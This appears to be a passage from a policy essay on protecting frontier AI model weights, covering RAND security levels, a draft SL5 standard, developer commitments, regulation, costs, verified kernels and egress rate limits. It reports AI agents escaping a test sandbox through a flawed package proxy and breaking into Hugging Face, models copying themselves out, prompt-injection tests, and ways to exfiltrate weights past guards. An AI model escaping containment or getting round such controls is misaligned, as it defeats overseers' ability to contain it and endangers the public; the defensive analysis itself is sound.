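SL3 requires minimal code around the weights, which is the old idea of a small trusted computing base. From SL4 upward, however, RAND no longer trusts software assurance or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and wants special hardware to enforce the rules. A verified kernel on an ordinary server would therefore not be enough. RAND's lists include two outside standards, FedRAMP High (a US government standard for cloud services) at SL4 and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret data at SL5, but no Common Criteria rating.

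RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, a developer has little reason to pay for assurance beyond SL3.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, has since tried to turn the top level into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among other contributors, but this does not imply that either company endorses the draft. The task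 force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

No kernel can stop an employee from giving away research methods in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to these methods.

### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic has not firmly committed to protecting its model weights against hostile states. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which it introduced in May 2025 and described then as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. The policy also has a threshold for AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone. It commits instead to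 completing ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment. Earlier versions of its RSP required it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise the more careful company falls behind. AI developers may end up waiting for one another, as vendors and agencies did over highly rated systems in the 1980s.

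Google uses a scale based on RAND's. In April 2026 it raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The article also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. The framework's previous version called for Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

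OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to reducing severe risks before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development if the model reaches its Critical threshold. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical. The company had to improvise one in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stronger encryption and protection for model weights, isolated test environments and a pause for any Astra work that did not meet the new rules. By August 18 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

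All three companies want more security and have published plans for it, but there is no public sign that any of them has sought a high-assurance certificate for the software that protects its model weights.

### A buyer who insists

The successful separation products usually had a buyer or regulator who insisted on the evidence. AI developers may soon have one too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their only permitted route out was a proxy for downloading software packages, and they escaped by exploiting a flaw in it.

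That incident involved agents getting out, but the same barriers also help stop attackers from getting in and stealing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat and expect defenses against it to overlap substantially with those against hostile states.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show compliance by following the accompanying code of practice, which calls for them to define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A company can meet both requirements without a certified kernel.

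The penalties are large enough to matter. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, almost forty times the estimated cost of building a kernel like LOCK. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped, so the Commission may not have to decide what "adequate" means.

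California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A ruling against OpenAI would give developers a reason to keep evidence of their precautions. But a court can judge precautions from expert testimony and internal records, so a well-documented security review might help a company in such a case as much as a certificate would.

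*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that come closer to creating a demanding buyer. All three would set up a federal regulator that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Those evaluators could insist on proof that a guard works. None of the bills was law as of December 4.

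Customers also add pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses and governments increasingly want technical guarantees before they share sensitive data, and that a few already require confidential computing before they buy. These customers mainly want to keep their data from the AI company, but the same hardware can also hide the model's weights from a cloud provider.

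Demand for security is therefore much stronger than it was for SCOMP or NetTop. Demand for independent evidence is growing too, but nobody with the power to refuse has yet required it at a high level of assurance.

### Cost without customers

Rebuilding LOCK's software would cost about $32 million. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The rebuild would cost about 0.3% of that, or seven hours of revenue. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so it had no surplus to spend, but $32 million is also only about 0.3% of the loss.

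A developer protecting its own machines recovers its spending by preventing theft rather than through sales. If losing the weights would cost the company $1 billion, a $32 million kernel would pay for itself by lowering the chance of theft over its lifetime by 3.2 percentage points. The company might still spend too little, because it would not bear all the harm if a hostile state used the stolen model. Gekker and colleagues want public money for security measures that no single company can justify commercially.

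AI-written proofs could reduce the $32 million considerably, but the savings would hardly matter to a frontier developer. The larger cost comes from security slowing down everyone else's work. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing loses $100 million for every 1% that a new system slows it down. For a proposed hardware device to protect weights, Gekker and colleagues set a target slowdown of less than 10%, which could still cost this company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

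OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much disruption a developer will tolerate for security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the stricter isolation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

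These are much greater sacrifices than buying a kernel, and OpenAI made them within weeks of a public failure. They count strongly against the premise that cost would stop a developer, at least after an incident. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments with extreme security, mostly to measure in advance how much productivity its staff would lose when running real workloads in them.

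### Certificates and release schedules

Delay is a more serious obstacle. Green Hills' first evaluation took three years. A developer that started a similar one in December 2026 would finish in December 2029, at the end of the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants its standard to be usable. The fastest EAL4 evaluation in GAO's sample took nine months, which is also longer than the six months the task force allows for switching to SL5.

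The mismatch between evaluation times and product cycles is worse for AI hardware. In June 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would release new data-center chips every year. At that pace, a nine-month evaluation begun at a chip's release would end three months before its successor goes on sale, and a three-year evaluation would end two years after. Developers keep using older chips, but a new frontier model, whose weights are the most worth stealing, is likely to need the newest ones.

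The software that runs the models changes even faster, because engineers revise it whenever they release a model or find a quicker way to serve one. Even the companies' security rules change within three years. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026.

So a certificate covering a developer's whole server would nearly always be out of date. But delay prevents adoption only if the developer has to wait for the certificate. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI developer may install a kernel as soon as it is ready and have it evaluated later, or never. Its engineers would still need to keep the assurance evidence up to date. That has become more realistic since Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to repair the xv6 proof, which took under an hour for most kernel changes.

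### Drivers and libraries for accelerators

AI models run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors that do many calculations in parallel. To answer a user, a serving program calls libraries of mathematical routines, the libraries send work to a driver, and the driver passes it to the accelerator, which runs its own firmware. Most of this software is written for Linux. A separation kernel without this software could protect a stored file of the model's weights but could not run the model.

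The obvious remedy, running Linux and its drivers in a partition as Lynx did, would leave the trusted computing base for the weights almost as large as before. Suppose a developer puts the serving program, Linux and the accelerator driver in one partition and everything else in others. This usefully confines an attacker who takes over the company's billing software to the billing partition. But the weights are in the same partition as Linux, the libraries and the driver, so an attacker who finds a flaw there can read them without crossing any boundary that the separation kernel enforces.

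The missing software is a different problem for AI developers than it was for NetTop, because NetTop could leave Windows untrusted, while AI developers need a large software stack that handles the secret itself.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) shows how much can run on a verified kernel without that stack. Alhindi built a team of five AI agents that pay a small firm's invoices, with each agent and each tool in its own partition. The agent that reads suppliers' email cannot make payments, and each payment needs one agent to approve it and another to send it. On a standard test in which attackers hide instructions in the text that agents read, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. When Alhindi also gave the attacker control of an agent's code, the kernel still blocked 73% of the attacks.

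The prototype needed 22 partitions, half of them for drivers and network software. It ran on an emulated processor, while the language model ran elsewhere and a small relay program passed messages between them. This arrangement suits agents because they need little more than a network connection to the model, but the model's weights remain on a conventional server with an accelerator.

Developers could avoid trusting the host's software stack if the accelerator protected the weights itself. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the accelerator receives encrypted weights and decrypts them internally, and the host computer cannot read the memory that holds them even if an attacker controls its operating system. Nobody then has to verify the host's kernel, drivers and libraries, because they are no longer part of the trusted computing base.

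Current chips do not go that far. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. They also describe a subtler problem, the composition attack, in which a hostile host sends the accelerator only approved operations, but in an order that moves pieces of the weights into an output the host is allowed to read. They suggest two defenses in the draft. Firmware could accept operations only in approved sequences, or developers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those leak nothing.

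### Replacing the host system

A developer could still adopt separation in three forms. It could replace the operating system on its servers, guard a single route to the weights with a small verified component, or separate its systems with ordinary products and no outside certificate. The four obstacles affect these forms differently:

| | Whole host system | One guarded path | No outside certificate |
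|---|---|---|---|
| Who would require it | Nobody yet | Possibly customers or regulators | The developer itself |
| Main cost | Rebuilding the servers' software | Limiting what may leave | Slower research |
| Effect of new hardware | Fresh evidence for each generation | Little, if the interface stays the same | Engineers adapt at once |
| Accelerator software | Must move to the new system | Can stay on Linux | Can stay on Linux |

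The best reason to replace the whole host is that a hostile state may have many flaws that the software's makers don't know about. RAND cites prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one such flaw, and an earlier RAND study found that an outsider typically takes five years to discover one independently. An attacker with fifty can get past several layers of ordinary software. If the kernel is correctly proved, none of the fifty can be a coding error in that kernel. AI strengthens this argument, since OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly by a model's ability to find and exploit such flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

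A small kernel without a proof gives less protection. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that people have found critical flaws in commercial small-kernel systems, among them QNX, Lynx and INTEGRITY (the product family that includes the certified INTEGRITY-178B). Heiser helped create seL4, a rival to all three, but his point applies to any developer who chooses a kernel by size alone.

On the other hand, a proof of the kernel does not cover the accelerator's driver or firmware, and an attacker who has fifty flaws needs only one of them to be in that code. A developer that follows the SL5 draft would treat the host as hostile anyway, so perfecting the host's kernel would add little protection for the weights. There is no public sign that a frontier developer has tried it. Alhindi's prototype suggests that the effort would be better spent on the machines where agents run, because those machines need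 few drivers and the agents are the likely attackers.

### Guarding one path

Model weights are very large, and most model outputs are small. A developer can use this difference by sending all traffic out of the weight servers through a device that blocks anything above a fixed rate. An attacker who controls every server behind the device would still need a long time to get the weights out.

An attacker would need about 231 days to copy two terabytes of weights through a device that lets out at most 100 kilobytes per second, even if they used the entire allowance and nobody noticed. A token, the short piece of text that a model writes at each step, takes up roughly four bytes, so the same allowance carries 25,000 tokens per second, enough for a good deal of internal research. The device only has to count bytes, so engineers could verify it completely, and it wouldn't need to change when the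 developer buys new accelerators.

Versions of this idea are already in use or in draft. Anthropic included limits on outbound traffic in its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues would place the systems that use the weights in a separate "Weight Enclave" and make a hardware limit the final barrier. They also require certified devices in one place, between sites, where traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, both validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Such devices perform a small, stable function and have an existing market, so the obstacles that stopped certified operating systems hardly apply to them.

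RAND's experts, however, argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them highly effective and inexpensive, while others thought they would be useless unless they severely harmed legitimate work. Both could be right, depending on how much output has to get through. A public service that writes ten million tokens per second sends out 40 megabytes per second. If one device had to let all of it through, an attacker who took over the whole channel could copy the same weights in about 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their approach works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. The approach may also rule out training one model across several sites, which requires constant heavy traffic between them.

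A guard on one path is also useless if an attacker can take the weights by another. In a talk titled *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to move them into data centers. An attacker may not even need to copy the weights, because a competitor can collect enough of a model's answers to train a second model to imitate it. A byte counter cannot distinguish those answers from ordinary use.

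A more ambitious guard would enclose the accelerator as well. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and does only the calculations needed to answer requests. Gekker and colleagues call it a secure weight module. It would have no operating system kernel, hypervisor or drivers, which they think might make it simple enough to verify formally. The leaders they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities, just above formal verification, while confidential computing came fourth. The complete module is probably several years away, and firms estimate that making it resist tampering by states would by itself take 18 months to four years. The module resembles a smart card chip but would do far more computing.

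### Separation without a certificate

The quickest option is to separate systems with ordinary tools and let the developer's own engineers decide whether the result is good enough. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident. It required stronger sandboxes for all workloads that run model-written code, cut risky workloads off from the Internet, and removed shared services that might have flaws. It designed the network controls so that breaking into one workload or service would not be enough to reach the Internet or another internal network. Each workload could resume only after it met the new requirements.

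Anthropic has moved in the same direction, but with more doubts. In May 2026, it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, although it had not focused on comparable physical security. Gekker and colleagues report that cloud companies are also working with AI developers, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that run the developers' models.

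Speed is the strongest argument for this approach. OpenAI changed its isolation rules within weeks, much less time than a Common Criteria evaluation takes. Developers can also fix the worst weaknesses first, instead of spending years on one component while copies of the weights remain on laptops. No law or customer currently demands a certificate, so developers lose no business by going without one.

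The July escape is the strongest argument against it. OpenAI had separated those agents from the Internet, and its engineers presumably believed that the package proxy was safe, but they did not have to convince anyone outside the company. A hostile state would look for the same kind of mistake more patiently, and the developer might never learn that the state had succeeded.

Attestation, a feature of confidential computing, is a partial substitute for a certificate. The processor signs a statement identifying the exact software it has loaded, and a customer can check the signature before sending any data. Somebody still has to examine the software for flaws, because attestation only proves which software is running.

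It is unclear who would check an AI developer's security. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager would accredit its facilities, so the company would in effect approve itself. Gekker and colleagues write that regulators and companies lack practical ways to check whether an AI developer complies with security standards, and that no commercial testing team can fully imitate a top state attacker. They propose government-led attack exercises and detailed specifications for elite testing teams, including access to the developer's code. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests and would gain from the demand. But an exercise of this kind could take only months, as the NSA's two attacks on NetTop did, and the testers could repeat it whenever the hardware changed.

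Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the top security level. Under such a program, the government could supply attackers to test systems and the authority to reject weak ones. It already has that authority over its own classified networks, but it would need a contract or a new law to have it over the private networks that hold frontier model weights.
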